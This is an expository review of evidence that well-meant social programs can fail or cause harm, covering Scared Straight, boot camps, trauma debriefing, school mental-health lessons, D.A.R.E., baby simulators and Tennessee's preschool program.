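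In *Scared Straight Continues, Despite Misgivings*, Lee describes an episode from the fourth season in which two young sisters visit a county jail in Georgia and a prisoner tells one of them how she could beat her up. By then, neither Georgia nor the federal government would fund such tours, because of the evidence and the legal risk to jails, but the tours are cheap enough to continue without that money. Some courts have also ordered visits. Lee spoke to a 27-year-old man who had been sentenced ten years earlier for possessing a small amount of marijuana, and whose sentence had included a trip to a Florida jail. He said he was still breaking the same law. His case is weak evidence about whether the visits work, as are the film's 16 successes.

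Prisoners can also talk to teenagers without trying to frighten them. The Appeal describes workshops in Washington state in which prisoners tell school pupils, sometimes by phone, how they came to commit their crimes. A prisoner who has taken part co-wrote the article. The organisers and a student praise the workshops, but the article reports no comparison with pupils who did not attend, and many people once praised Scared Straight just as warmly.

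### Boot camps

Boot camps also try to change young offenders through harsh experience, but they last months instead of hours. Georgia and Oklahoma opened the first camps for adult offenders in 1983, and camps for juveniles followed. *Effects of Correctional Boot Camps on Offending* (Wilson, MacKenzie and Mitchell, 2005) describes the usual routine. New arrivals have their heads shaved and join a "platoon". They rise early, wear uniforms, drill, exercise and address staff by military titles. Anyone who misbehaves must immediately do push-ups or something similar. Families often attend a graduation ceremony at the end. Juvenile camps put less emphasis on hard labour, and the law requires them to provide schooling.

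Supporters believed this strict, orderly atmosphere would help offenders grow up and change. Critics replied that it was the opposite of the supportive relationships that good therapy depends on, and some expected the camps to increase crime.

Wilson and colleagues found 32 studies, which made 43 comparisons between people sent to a camp and people dealt with in another way. Their odds ratios are inverted here to match the figures for prison visits, so a figure above 1 means more reoffending after camp. The average is 0.98, with an interval from 0.88 to 1.11. If half of the comparison group reoffended, the interval implies a rate of about 47 to 53 percent in the camp group. This result is precise enough to make a large average effect in either direction unlikely, unlike most of the null findings from single prison-visit trials. For the 17 comparisons of juveniles, the average is 1.06, and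 the wider interval, from 0.87 to 1.32, leaves more room for harm.

Most of these studies were weaker than the prison-visit trials, because only four of the 43 comparisons used random assignment. Three of those four left out participants who dropped out of camp, which should have made the camps look better than they were. Even so, camp participants in the four trials did slightly worse than the controls (1.09, with an interval from 0.72 to 1.64), though the difference could easily be due to chance.

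The results also varied much more than chance would explain. Although the average effect was almost exactly zero, some camps had better results than the alternative and others had worse ones.

### Compared with what?

It would be wrong to conclude that boot camps are safer than prison visits because one average shows no effect and the other shows harm. In the prison-visit trials, the control group got no visit and nothing in its place. The people compared with boot camp participants were mostly in prison, in another institution or on probation. Wilson and colleagues' results depend a good deal on which of these it was:

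| What the comparison group got | Number of comparisons | Odds ratio for reoffending after camp |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 3 | 1.79 (1.19 to 2.70) |
| Other residential treatment (juveniles only) | 16 | 1.00 (0.83 to 1.20) |
| A mixture of probation and prison | 5 | 0.97 (0.70 to 1.33) |
| Jail or prison | 17 | 0.87 (0.76 to 1.00) |
| Something else | 2 | 1.69 (1.02 to 2.86) |

Sixteen of the 17 juvenile comparisons were between boot camps and other residential programs. They show that, on average, a boot camp is about as good or as bad for teenagers as the institution they would otherwise have gone to. If living in an institution with other offenders makes teenagers more likely to commit crimes, boot camps could be just as harmful, and these comparisons would not detect it.

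The comparisons with probation suggest this may be so, since people sent to camp did markedly worse than people supervised at home. But there are only three of these comparisons, and courts tend to give probation to people who are already less likely to reoffend. Wilson and colleagues advise giving them little weight. Still, a judge's decision should depend heavily on the alternative to camp. Finding no clear difference in reoffending between camp and prison might justify using a camp that is shorter or cheaper than a prison sentence, but it doesn't justify sending a boy to camp who would otherwise have gone home.

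### Did counselling help?

Many camps combined the drill with counselling, drug treatment or other therapy. In the 14 comparisons of juvenile camps with counselling, participants reoffended about as often as the comparison groups (0.98, interval 0.83 to 1.15). In the three without counselling, they reoffended more (1.47, interval 1.09 to 1.96). At best, then, counselling prevented the increase in reoffending, but it did not make the camps effective at reducing crime.

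Even this is uncertain, because three comparisons are very few and the gap narrowed when Wilson and colleagues adjusted for differences in the studies' methods. Camps that focused mainly on therapy also did somewhat better than the others, but the difference was not significant. The UK's College of Policing tells police forces that camps with an evidence-based therapeutic focus saw the largest reductions in reoffending. That may be true of the averages, but it doesn't show that the therapy caused the difference, let alone that the drill contributed anything. None of these studies compared the same therapy with and without a boot camp.

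### Harms that reoffending rates leave out

In January 2006, 14-year-old Martin Lee Anderson died after guards struck and restrained him on his first day at the Bay County boot camp in Florida. The state abolished its juvenile boot camps within months, and a jury later acquitted the guards of manslaughter. Wilson and colleagues had included the camp in their review, using a 1997 study that tracked reoffending among its first seven platoons.

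The reoffending rate does not reflect a boy's death in custody, or an injury or humiliation that leads to no crime. Similar incidents have happened on prison visits. In 2001, guards at a jail in Washington, DC, strip-searched schoolchildren on a tour, apparently without their superiors' knowledge. The guards defended themselves by citing the success of Scared Straight.

Larger trials would not solve this problem, because deaths are too rare for any realistic trial to detect a difference. A camp's safety has to be judged from records of injuries, restraints and complaints, preferably kept by someone who doesn't run it. Those records should be compared with records from ordinary institutions, since young people get hurt there too. A recent camp in New Zealand had no fights during its residential phase, according to its evaluators, while fights happened regularly in the country's other youth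 justice residences.

### New Zealand tries again

New Zealand had run military-style academies for young offenders before its children's ministry, Oranga Tamariki, began a new pilot in July 2024. An expert quoted by the public broadcaster RNZ in *A stack of evidence says boot camps aren't successful* said an evaluation had found the earlier academies expensive and no better at preventing reoffending than an ordinary youth justice residence. The new pilot had ten places for teenagers who had committed serious and repeated offences. They spent three months in residence, with drill and marching but also therapy, tutoring and Māori cultural education. They then had nine months of support at home, with a mentor for up to 30 hours a week in the early stages.

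Oranga Tamariki's *Military-Style Academy Pilot* reports that seven of the participants reoffended seriously enough to go back into residence for a time. The ministry and its minister nevertheless called the pilot a success, according to RNZ's *Minister, OT hail boot camp success despite majority reoffending* (2025). The ministry argued that the participants had been some of the country's most serious young offenders, and that the aim was for them to offend less often and less seriously.

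In the evaluation firm Tiria's *Final evaluation report Military-Style Academy Pilot* (2025), ministry analysts compared nine of the participants with nine boys who had similar records and had received the same kind of custodial order but had not joined the pilot. For each boy, they compared offences in the six months after release with those in the six months before he went into custody.

| | Pilot (9) | Matched boys (9) | All other boys on such orders (51) |
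|---|---|---|---|
| Committed fewer offences than before | 67% | 78% | 75% |
| Lower total seriousness | 67% | 67% | 69% |
| Less serious worst offence | 67% | 22% | 49% |
| Had reoffended within six weeks (smoothed figures) | 20% | 67% | 49% |

Two thirds of the participants committed fewer offences than before, but so did a slightly larger share of those who never joined the pilot. Courts tend to lock up teenagers after a few unusually bad months, so their behaviour is likely to improve afterwards even without any intervention. Some participants also went back into custody during the six months after release, which left them less time to offend.

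The pilot group did no better than the matched boys on the total seriousness of their offending, but it did better on the seriousness of the worst offence and the time before reoffending. Six of the nine boys had a less serious worst offence than before, compared with two of the matched nine. With so few boys, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 15 percent of the time, and the analysts looked at several outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely. The delay in reoffending may be real, but it would be hard to attribute it to the military-style training, because the participants had volunteered and had far more support in those first weeks than young people usually get. Tiria describes the results as indicative only. That is fair because a study of nine boys could miss a large benefit or a serious harm.

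One participant died in a road crash during the community phase, and there is no evidence that the program was to blame. A second camp, also for ten volunteers, began in March 2026, with the residential stay extended to four months (RNZ, *Second Oranga Tamariki boot camp will see youth stay four months*, 2026). In early September, the opposition Labour Party called on the government to abandon the camps after two alleged assaults (Tukaki, *Boot Camp Backlash*, 2026).

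By then, a law to make the academies permanent was almost through Parliament. Claire Achmad, the Children's Commissioner, had called it unnecessary and unsupported by evidence in Mana Mokopuna's *Likely youth justice law a damaging and backwards step on children's rights* (2026). The law lets courts order young offenders into an academy, whereas both pilots relied on volunteers. New Zealand Parliament's *Oranga Tamariki (Responding to Serious Youth Offending) Amendment Bill* (2026) records that it received royal assent on 24 September. The second group was then a little over six months into its year.

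## Can psychological help offered to everyone leave some people worse off?

Unlike prison visits and boot camps, which are meant to be unpleasant, psychological debriefing is meant to comfort. A trained person meets people who have just been through a frightening event, encourages them to talk about it, and assures them that their reactions are normal. Del Mar (2002), in *Should we debrief and counsel people who have had psychological shock?*, recalls that after the massacre at Port Arthur in Tasmania, teams of counsellors flew to the scene for anyone who wanted to talk.

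Jeffrey Mitchell, a psychologist and former firefighter, published the most widely used debriefing method in 1983. Army commanders had debriefed their soldiers after battles since the First World War, and Mitchell thought emergency crews faced similar stress. *Revisiting the debriefing debate* (2023) describes the method as a single meeting of one to three hours, usually held one to three days after the event, for a group who went through it together. A mental health professional leads the meeting with a trained colleague from the group's own occupation. It has seven phases. After an introduction, the members describe what happened, what they thought at the time, how they reacted, and what symptoms they have had since. The leaders then explain common stress reactions and ways of coping, and finish by answering questions and pointing people to further help.

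Debriefing was mainly meant to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which people keep reliving an event, avoid anything that reminds them of it, and stay on edge. Hospitals and other services soon adapted it for individuals, including burns patients, victims of violent crime, women who had difficult births and people hurt in road accidents. These people had no crew to sit with, and most had never prepared for anything like what had happened to them.

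### Burns and road accidents

Two trials with long follow-ups did most to turn opinion against debriefing. In one, Bisson and colleagues randomly assigned burns patients to a debriefing or no debriefing. They reported in 1997 that 26 percent of the debriefed patients had PTSD after 13 months, compared with 9 percent of the controls. However, the debriefed patients happened to have worse burns. According to *Revisiting the debriefing debate*, the difference in PTSD rates disappeared once analysts accounted for burn severity.

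The other trial, by Hobbs, Mayou and colleagues, studied 106 people admitted to a hospital in Oxford after road accidents. The researchers used random numbers to assign 54 of them to a debriefing of about an hour, mostly within two days of the accident. A researcher went through the accident with them in detail, encouraged them to express their feelings, and stressed that talking about the experience was better than suppressing it. Del Mar reports that four months later the average score for intrusive memories and avoidance had risen from 15 to 16 in the debriefed group and fallen from 15 to 13 in the control group. By then the researchers had lost touch with 12 of the 54 debriefed patients but only three of the 52 controls.

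*Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims* (Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs, 2003) reports results after three years, when only 61 of the 106 patients (58 percent) were still in the study. The debriefed patients and the controls did not differ significantly in trauma symptoms overall. But the debriefed patients reported more psychiatric symptoms in general, more pain, more trouble with everyday life and with money, and less enjoyment of travelling as passengers. Six of them (20 percent) described major long-term health problems, compared with one of the controls (3 percent).

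The patients who did worst had been the most distressed at the start. Among people whose first scores were in the top quarter, the controls recovered to about the same level as everyone else, while the debriefed patients still had symptoms after three years. For patients with low first scores, debriefing seemed to make no difference. This is the trial's most quoted result, though it comes from about 17 people. It is worrying because the most distressed patients are the ones a hospital would most want to help.

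As in the burns trial, the debriefed group happened to include more badly hurt patients. Their median hospital stay was eight days, against four for the controls, and those still in the study after three years had worse arm and leg injuries than the controls. When Mayou and colleagues adjusted for injuries, several of the differences became borderline, though those in pain and everyday functioning remained clear. A worse injury seems a more likely cause of pain three years later than an hour's conversation, and the adjustment may not have fully accounted for it, because a summary score for severity may miss some of what makes one broken leg heal worse than another. The two trials give good reason to suspect harm, but chance differences between the groups could explain much of what they found.

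### The verdict on debriefing and the reply to it

*Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, a Cochrane review that Bisson co-wrote, covers 15 randomized trials of single debriefing sessions. Most were of poor quality, and the reviewers could not pool data from six. They found no evidence that debriefing prevented PTSD or reduced depression or anxiety. Between six and 13 months afterwards, people who had been debriefed had slightly worse trauma symptoms (effect size 0.26, confidence interval 0.01 to 0.50). One trial found significantly more PTSD among them after a year (odds ratio 2.51, confidence interval 1.24 to 5.09). This is presumably the burns trial, although its PTSD rates of 26 and 9 percent would give an odds ratio of about 3.6. The reviewers concluded that "compulsory debriefing of victims of trauma should cease".

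Defenders of debriefing reply that these trials did not test Mitchell's method. Some sessions lasted less than an hour, and some of the people running them had little training. The debriefers also took individual patients through the event in detail, whereas Mitchell had asked trained teams for a brief overview. Mayou and colleagues accept that their session differed from Mitchell's in several of these ways. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes treatment guidelines for the health service in England, acknowledged in 2005 that no trial of team debriefing had met its standards.

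This is a fair objection to the claim that team debriefing does harm, but it does not show that it works. *Revisiting the debriefing debate* pooled 21 studies of debriefing after traumatic events at work, including some without a control group, to test whether it does. A negative effect size here means fewer PTSD symptoms.

| Type of study | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Same people before and after debriefing, no control group | −1.78 (−2.93 to −0.64) |
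| Control group, but chance did not decide who was in it | −0.19 (−0.45 to 0.06) |
| Randomized trials | −0.05 (−0.20 to 0.10) |

Without a control group, debriefing looks like one of the most powerful treatments in psychology, because people's natural recovery is mistaken for an effect of the treatment. The randomized trials found almost no benefit.

The five trials of team debriefing, whose participants were mostly soldiers, make a large average benefit or harm unlikely. One did find significant harm (effect size 0.62), among 52 researchers in Uganda who had been interviewing children about violence. The 2023 review argues that Cochrane's verdict may have been premature, partly because studies of a single session showed a small benefit (−0.19, interval −0.37 to −0.02). But that figure includes studies that did not assign debriefing at random, and it comes from one of many subgroup comparisons,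 so it only weakly supports bringing debriefing back.

Guidelines still advise against debriefing. NICE's 2018 guideline tells clinicians not to offer it to prevent or treat PTSD, and *Prevention of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder After Trauma* reports that most other guidelines now advise against routine single sessions for adults. A 2026 review, *Leveraging the Single-Session Intervention approach to address psychological distress*, also found no evidence that a single debriefing prevents PTSD, though it relied on two reviews from 2002 and 2003. In one of them, the trials with the longest follow-ups were the most likely to show harm.

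The evidence does not support recommending longer help for everyone either. The 2019 Cochrane review *Multiple session early psychological interventions for prevention of post-traumatic stress disorder* found 27 trials. People who got several sessions were less likely to have PTSD three to six months later (risk ratio 0.62, confidence interval 0.41 to 0.93), but the evidence was of low certainty and average symptom severity hardly differed. None of the trials reported on adverse effects, so they cannot show that the sessions were safe.

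Cochrane suggests a "screen and treat" approach instead, in which services check on people after a trauma and treat those whose symptoms persist. Mayou and colleagues likewise recommend immediate practical support, followed by proven psychological treatment for those who still need it. Both proposals help people in distress without putting everyone through a treatment that most don't need.

### Mental health lessons for whole classes

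Schools have offered psychological help to everyone on a much larger scale. In a universal program, every pupil in a class gets lessons on mental health, whether or not they have problems. The lessons often borrow from treatments that work for patients, such as cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts, and mindfulness, which teaches them to notice thoughts and feelings without reacting to them.

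*Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of universal school-based mindfulness training* (Kuyken, Ball and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest trial of mindfulness lessons, MYRIAD, which involved 84 British secondary schools and 8,376 pupils, mostly aged 11 to 13. The researchers randomly assigned schools either to add ten mindfulness lessons, taught by their own teachers, or to continue their usual social and emotional teaching. A year later, the effect size was 0.005 for depression (interval −0.05 to 0.06), 0.02 for emotional and behavioural difficulties, and 0.02 for wellbeing. The intervals are narrow enough to rule out an important benefit or harm to the average pupil.

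The pupils who had the lessons, most of whom hardly practised at home, did slightly worse on five of the 28 secondary outcomes. Straight after the lessons, they reported more hyperactivity and more symptoms of panic and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and they scored lower on mindfulness itself. A year later, they still reported more hyperactivity, and their teachers saw more emotional symptoms in them.

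As in the Oxford trial, the pupils who were already struggling seemed to do worst. *School-based mindfulness training in early adolescence* (Montero-Marin, Allwood and colleagues, 2022) used pupils' starting scores and backgrounds to identify a high-risk group, about a quarter of the total. After a year, high-risk pupils in the mindfulness schools scored about 1.5 points worse on a 60-point depression scale than similar pupils in the other schools, an effect size of about 0.12. The researchers call the difference too small to matter clinically, and they did not correct for their many comparisons. They still advise against giving these lessons to every pupil and warn that the lessons may be unsuitable for those who already have symptoms.

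A later analysis, *Adolescents' trajectories of mental health in the MYRIAD trial* (Guzman Holst, Skripkauskaite and colleagues, 2025), grouped pupils by whether their problems stayed low, stayed high, grew or shrank over the year. Pupils who had mindfulness lessons were no more likely than the others to be in any of these groups, including the group whose problems grew. This is evidence against serious harm to a sizeable minority, but the analysis could easily miss a small harm, because a change of 1.5 points would seldom move a pupil from one group to another.

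The WISE Teens program in Sydney had worse results. Its eight weekly lessons of about 50 minutes taught skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for people who struggle to control intense emotions. Longer programs of 20 to 30 sessions had shown some promise, according to The Mental Elf, a website that reviews mental health research, but schools wanted one that would fit into a term. Harvey and colleagues compared 598 pupils aged about 13 who were assigned to the lessons with 566 who were not. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that total difficulties, depression and anxiety all rose significantly among those who had the lessons. Boys did worse than girls, though the effect was significant in both.

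England's Department for Education funded a trial of two mental health awareness programs with 12,166 pupils aged 13 and 14 in 153 schools. Both programs had done well in trials abroad. In Youth Aware of Mental Health, outside instructors gave five lessons based on role play. In The Guide, teachers gave six lessons on mental disorders, stigma and where to find help. *Effectiveness of school mental health awareness interventions* (Deighton, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) found that after three to six months, pupils taught The Guide knew more about mental health and were more willing to seek help. But nine to 12 months after the lessons, pupils in both programs had more emotional difficulties than the controls, with effect sizes of 0.08 (0.02 to 0.14) for Youth Aware and 0.09 (0.03 to 0.15) for The Guide. Pupils taught The Guide were also less satisfied with their lives. Deighton and colleagues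 recommend neither program for English secondary schools.

They also report that Youth Aware greatly reduced emotional difficulties in the short term among pupils who received all five lessons. This is hard to believe because the average effect across all pupils assigned to the program was about zero. To cancel out the gain, the other pupils would have had to get much worse, even though they received no lessons.

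### Is this more than chance?

Lucy Foulkes, a psychologist at Oxford, has done much to draw attention to these results. *Do no harm* (Foulkes and Stringaris, 2023) asked whether school programs might be causing harm. *Scoping review* (Guzman-Holst, Streckfuss Davis and colleagues, 2025), which Foulkes co-wrote, then searched for controlled evaluations of school programs based on CBT or mindfulness. Of 112 programs, ten had at least one negative outcome, and all ten were universal. Five of the 15 studies with the most reliable methods found a negative outcome, compared with two of the 75 with the least reliable.

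These counts are weaker evidence than they look. If a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes, it has about a 22 percent chance of appearing to find harm even when the lessons have no effect, so chance alone could produce ten such programs out of 112. The five reliable studies also include MYRIAD twice, once for its main results and once for its subgroups.

Bonell, Rose-Clarke and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection in *Avoiding erroneous decisions*. Their co-authors include Kuyken and Deighton, who led the MYRIAD and awareness trials. They count five significant results among MYRIAD's 62 main tests and consider its negative findings only slightly more frequent than chance would produce. But the published tables contain six, because hyperactivity was worse at both follow-ups. All six went against the mindfulness lessons, and chance alone would produce only one or two in that direction.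 The outcomes overlap, as McCord's did, but a slight real harm seems more likely than Bonell and colleagues allow. The difference on the hyperactivity scale was about 0.2 points out of 10.

The awareness trial is harder to dismiss, and Bonell and colleagues treat it as the plausible exception. Two different programs led to nearly the same rise in emotional difficulties, on a scale the researchers had chosen beforehand. But both groups were compared with the same control schools, so if pupils in those schools happened to have a good year, both programs would look harmful.

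Bonell and colleagues also argue that a tiny benefit matters when every child gets it, because it shifts the whole population. The same applies to harm. If 10 percent of pupils would otherwise score above the cut-off for serious difficulties, and lessons raise every pupil's score by 0.09 standard deviations, about 11.7 percent will score above it, which is 17 more pupils in every thousand.

Some universal programs do appear to help. Meta-analyses generally find small average improvements in the short term, although Foulkes, Guzman Holst and Andrews (2025), in *Potential harm from universal school-based mental health interventions*, point out that most of the underlying studies are poor. They also cite a high-quality trial in Bihar, India, where a program to improve the whole school, including its climate and levels of bullying, substantially reduced depression for two years. The alternatives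 to universal programs also differ from place to place. Venturo-Conerly, Osborn and colleagues (2023), replying to Foulkes and Stringaris, stress that most young people with mental illness get no treatment, especially in poorer countries, where specialists are scarce.

### How talking about distress might make it worse

One explanation for the debriefing results is that most people recover from a shock by themselves, and going over the event too soon disturbs their recovery. This fits the Oxford trial, where the patients with high scores who had no debriefing recovered. But no one measured the recovery process itself. Campfield and Hills also found that, among 77 employees of businesses such as hotels and petrol stations, those debriefed within ten hours improved far more than those who waited over two days. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because both groups were debriefed,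 and people assessed within hours of a frightening event may have had more room to improve.

Another possibility is that the help teaches people to dwell on their distress. Research in other settings has shown that rumination, or going over bad feelings again and again, makes symptoms worse, whether people do it alone or with a friend. Some pupils have said in interviews that mindfulness exercises made them think more about negative things or made them cry. The order in which skills are taught may also matter. One American CBT course taught pupils to notice negative thoughts but left challenging them until the last few sessions, and pupils who already had mild depression finished the course with more of the attitudes associated with it. Rumination is a less convincing explanation for MYRIAD's results, because pupils rarely did the exercises outside class.

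Foulkes and her colleague Jack Andrews have proposed that awareness lessons lead some young people to read ordinary worry or sadness as symptoms of a disorder. They may then avoid whatever makes them anxious, which makes the anxiety worse. Foulkes and Andrews call this the "prevalence inflation hypothesis". It fits the English awareness trial well, where the rise appeared across the whole group, but Bonell and colleagues point out that it fits mindfulness and CBT lessons less well, because they don't set out to teach pupils about disorders and much of the harm appeared in pupils who already had problems.

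It is also possible that nobody got worse. Lessons about mental health might make pupils better at recognising their feelings, or more willing to admit to them on a questionnaire. The researchers in the Uganda trial similarly thought debriefing might have made people more aware of their stress. The timing in the English trial counts somewhat against this explanation, because more accurate reporting should have shown up while the lessons were fresh. Among pupils who had The Guide, the gain in knowledge was largest at the first follow-up, when no rise in emotional difficulties had appeared. The rise came months later, after much of that gain had faded. In MYRIAD, teachers also noticed more emotional symptoms, which can't be explained by how pupils answered questionnaires. However, the teachers knew which lessons their school had given and rated only about half the pupils.

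The classroom setting may be part of the problem. Therapy patients have usually chosen to go and can speak in private, whereas a 13-year-old in a compulsory lesson has to think about painful feelings in front of classmates and may conclude that everyone else is coping better. Foulkes and colleagues report that no trial has yet tested whether any of these explanations accounts for the negative results in schools.

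## What did trials of D.A.R.E. and other school programs find?

Drug Abuse Resistance Education, or D.A.R.E., began in Los Angeles in 1983 to teach children to refuse drugs, and by the mid-1990s about half of American school districts used it. According to *Past and Future Directions of the D.A.R.E. Program* (Ringwalt, Greene and colleagues, 1994), it differed from other drug education in that trained, uniformed police officers taught it, following a highly structured curriculum. The core course had 17 weekly lessons, usually in the last year of elementary school.

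The designers assumed that children take up drugs largely because other children offer them and they lack the skill or confidence to say no. The officers therefore taught pupils facts about drugs, had them rehearse ways of refusing, and tried to raise their self-esteem. If the designers were right, pupils would first become more confident and better at resisting their friends, and fewer would then use drugs, two steps that researchers could check separately.

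### Did D.A.R.E. reduce drug use?

In 1994 Susan Ennett and colleagues pooled eight rigorous evaluations of D.A.R.E.'s short-term effects. The effect sizes for drug use ranged from 0.00 to 0.11, with a weighted average of 0.06 in the program's favour. If 20 percent of pupils would otherwise have used a drug, an average effect of that size would lower the figure to about 18 percent. If the effect had lasted, it would have been a modest success for such a cheap program.

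A trial in Kentucky suggests that any early benefit of D.A.R.E. did not last. *The effectiveness of Drug Abuse Resistance Education (project DARE)* (1996) reports that researchers randomly assigned 23 elementary schools to D.A.R.E., while eight comparison schools taught their own drug education unit. In *Project DARE* (1999), Lynam, Milich and colleagues assessed 1,002 of the former pupils again at age 20. They found few differences in drug use, attitudes to drugs or self-esteem, and D.A.R.E. pupils did not do better on any outcome. In a passage reproduced in Drug Policy Facts' *Absence of Beneficial Effects from Participation in DARE Program*, Lynam and colleagues report that the two groups also did not differ in their resistance to peer pressure, which was the first step in the program's theory.

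The comparison pupils in the Kentucky trial also had drug education, so the trial shows only that D.A.R.E. was no better than what schools were already doing.

### More drug use in the suburbs

The claim that D.A.R.E. increases drug use comes mainly from an Illinois study, *Assessing the Effects of School-Based Drug Education* (Rosenbaum and Hanson, 1998), which surveyed 1,798 pupils every year from sixth to twelfth grade. Overall, the lessons had no lasting effect on a wide range of drug-use measures. But suburban pupils who had taken D.A.R.E. used slightly more drugs than those who had not, a statistically significant difference. Researchers call it a boomerang effect when a program increases the behaviour it was meant to reduce.

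The suburban result is weak evidence of harm. Rosenbaum and Hanson tested many outcomes in three kinds of community, so at least one false positive was quite likely. The trial also involved only 36 schools. If these were spread evenly, about a dozen were suburban, and one or two with an unusually unruly year group could have produced the result. In the same analysis, urban and rural pupils seemed to benefit somewhat from D.A.R.E. The evidence for the urban benefit is about as strong as the evidence for the suburban harm, but critics of the program seldom mention the benefit.

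None of the eight evaluations in the 1994 meta-analysis leaned towards harm either, though they covered only the short term. CEBCP's *Individuals*, part of a policing research centre's guide to what works, rates the Illinois trial as "No evidence of an effect". That seems right for the original course as a whole. A small boomerang effect among some pupils remains possible but has not been established.

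### What replaced the original course

D.A.R.E.'s national organisation at first disputed the research. It later agreed to help test a new course, Take Charge of Your Life, which researchers at the University of Akron had developed. D.A.R.E. officers taught it to older pupils, in seventh and ninth grade. The trial covered 83 groups of schools and more than 19,000 pupils, over ten times as many as in Illinois. In 2009 Zili Sloboda and colleagues reported that pupils assigned to the new course were more likely than the controls to be drinking and smoking by 11th grade. The course had no overall effect on marijuana use. The harm appeared among pupils who were not using these substances at the start, while those already using marijuana seemed to benefit.

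The increase in drinking and smoking is much better evidence of a boomerang effect than the suburban result, because it comes from the main comparison, which covered everyone in a very large trial. This makes it harder to assume that drug education is at worst a waste of time, though it doesn't show that the original course did harm, since the lessons and the pupils' ages were different.

D.A.R.E. dropped that course too, and in 2009 it adopted *keepin' it REAL*, which relies more on discussion and practising decisions. Researchers had tested this program in 35 middle schools in Phoenix, with better results, particularly for drinking, but ordinary teachers had taught it, mostly to Mexican American pupils. In 2017, Theodore Caputi and Thomas McLellan objected that nobody had tested the versions D.A.R.E. was using, and that results from Phoenix might not apply to the whole country. In 2023,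 William Hansen and colleagues reported encouraging results for the elementary version. Few children of that age drink or vape, though, so a convincing test would have to follow them through their teens, as the Illinois and Akron researchers did.

### The baby simulators

Some schools try to discourage teenage pregnancy by lending each girl an infant simulator, a lifelike doll that needs feeding and attention at all hours, in the hope that she will find caring for it exhausting. According to The Lancet's *Baby simulator programme may make teenage girls more, not less, likely* (2016), schools in 89 countries reportedly use such programs. No one had published evidence of their long-term effect before 2016.

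*Efficacy of infant simulator programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy*, by Brinkman, Johnson and colleagues, reports a trial of one version, Virtual Infant Parenting, in Perth, Western Australia. The researchers enrolled 57 of the 66 eligible schools and randomly assigned 28 to the program and 29 to the usual health lessons. The trial included 1,267 girls in the program schools and 1,567 in the others, all aged 13 to 15. The program involved six days of activities, with four one-hour classes and a weekend looking after the doll, according to ISRCTN, a public register of trials. The researchers followed the girls to age 20 through hospital and abortion clinic records, so the results did not depend on what the girls were willing to disclose.

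| By age 20 | Program (1,267 girls) | Usual lessons (1,567 girls) |
|---|---|---|
| Had given birth | 97 (8%) | 67 (4%) |
| Had an abortion as first pregnancy event | 113 (9%) | 101 (6%) |

If no girl appears in both rows, about 17 percent of the program group became pregnant, compared with 11 percent of the controls, a risk 1.55 times as high. After Brinkman and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the groups, the ratio fell to 1.36 (confidence interval 1.10 to 1.67). That is about four extra pregnancies for every hundred girls like the controls, and perhaps as few as one or as many as seven.

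The drop from 1.55 to 1.36 suggests that the program schools happened to have more girls who were already likely to become pregnant. This can easily happen when researchers assign only 57 schools and don't match them first. The adjustment may not have removed all of the imbalance, so the true harm could be smaller. But unmeasured differences would have to matter more than twice as much as those the researchers adjusted for to explain all of the remaining harm.

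The dolls' American manufacturer objected that the Australian program was only loosely based on its own, which includes much more classroom teaching. That is a fair reason not to apply the exact figure elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the longer course works. *Use of infant simulators does not reduce teenage pregnancies* (Barclay, 2016) mentions suggestions that some girls enjoyed the attention they got with the doll, or thought a real baby would be easier.

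This is a single trial in one city, and a second could well find a smaller effect or none. But it is stronger evidence of harm than the suburban result for D.A.R.E., because pregnancy was the main outcome, *Study protocol for the evaluation of an Infant Simulator based program* set out the design years before the results, and the harm appeared across the whole sample. These figures would be very unlikely if the program reduced teenage pregnancy by a useful amount.

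### Tennessee's preschools

Tennessee's state preschool program, or pre-K, teaches four-year-olds from low-income families for at least five and a half hours a day over a full school year. Each class has a licensed teacher and no more than 20 children. Vanderbilt University puts the program's cost at $86 million for the 2018–19 school year, when it served over 18,000 children. The program met nine of the ten quality standards that a national research institute then recommended.

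Many sites had more applicants than places, so researchers could compare children who won a place by lottery with those who didn't. In *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior*, Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues (2022) followed 2,990 children who had applied to 79 such sites for 2009 or 2010. Of these children, 1,852 were randomly offered a place and the other 1,138 were put on a waiting list.

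By sixth grade, when the children were about 12, those with an offer scored lower than the waiting-list children on all three state tests. The effect sizes were −0.13 for English, −0.18 for maths and −0.13 for science. Their school records were worse as well:

| Through sixth grade | Offered a place | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Had broken a school rule | 23.1% | 18.5% |
| Had committed a major offence, such as fighting | 13.7% | 10.9% |
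| Was in special education in sixth grade | 11.7% | 8.4% |
| Was in the expected grade or above | 87.2% | 88.1% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the last.

About 13 percent of the children offered a place in the lottery never attended, and 34 percent of the children on the waiting list got into the program anyway. The offer therefore changed attendance for about 53 children in every hundred. If the offer affected children only by getting them into preschool, the effect of attending is the effect of the offer divided by 0.53, or nearly twice as large. For maths, that is −0.33 standard deviations. A child who would have scored in the middle of the class without preschool would score at about the 37th percentile with it.

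### From ahead to behind

The same program had looked successful when the children were five. Vanderbilt University (2019) reports that pupils finished preschool well ahead on a combined achievement score, with an effect size of 0.32 among the 1,076 children whose parents had agreed to individual testing. The later rows of the next table give estimates, based on state tests, of the effect of attending for children like those in the program statewide.

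| When | Children | Reading or English | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of preschool | Those with parental consent | +0.32 (all subjects combined) | |
| Third grade | Both years' entrants | −0.18 | −0.29 |
| Fourth grade | 2009 entrants only | −0.29 | −0.37 |
| Fifth grade | 2010 entrants only | −0.29 | −0.25 |
| Sixth grade | Both years' entrants | −0.28 | −0.40 |

Most of the early lead had disappeared by the end of kindergarten. According to Brookings, by the end of first grade teachers rated the preschool group's work skills as weaker than the control group's. Durkin and colleagues write that the harm to achievement increased over the years, but the table shows a less regular pattern. The reading gap was as wide in fourth grade as in sixth, and the maths gap was narrower in fifth grade than in fourth. The state also changed its tests during these years and lost some of the scores in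 the process, so small changes between grades mean little.

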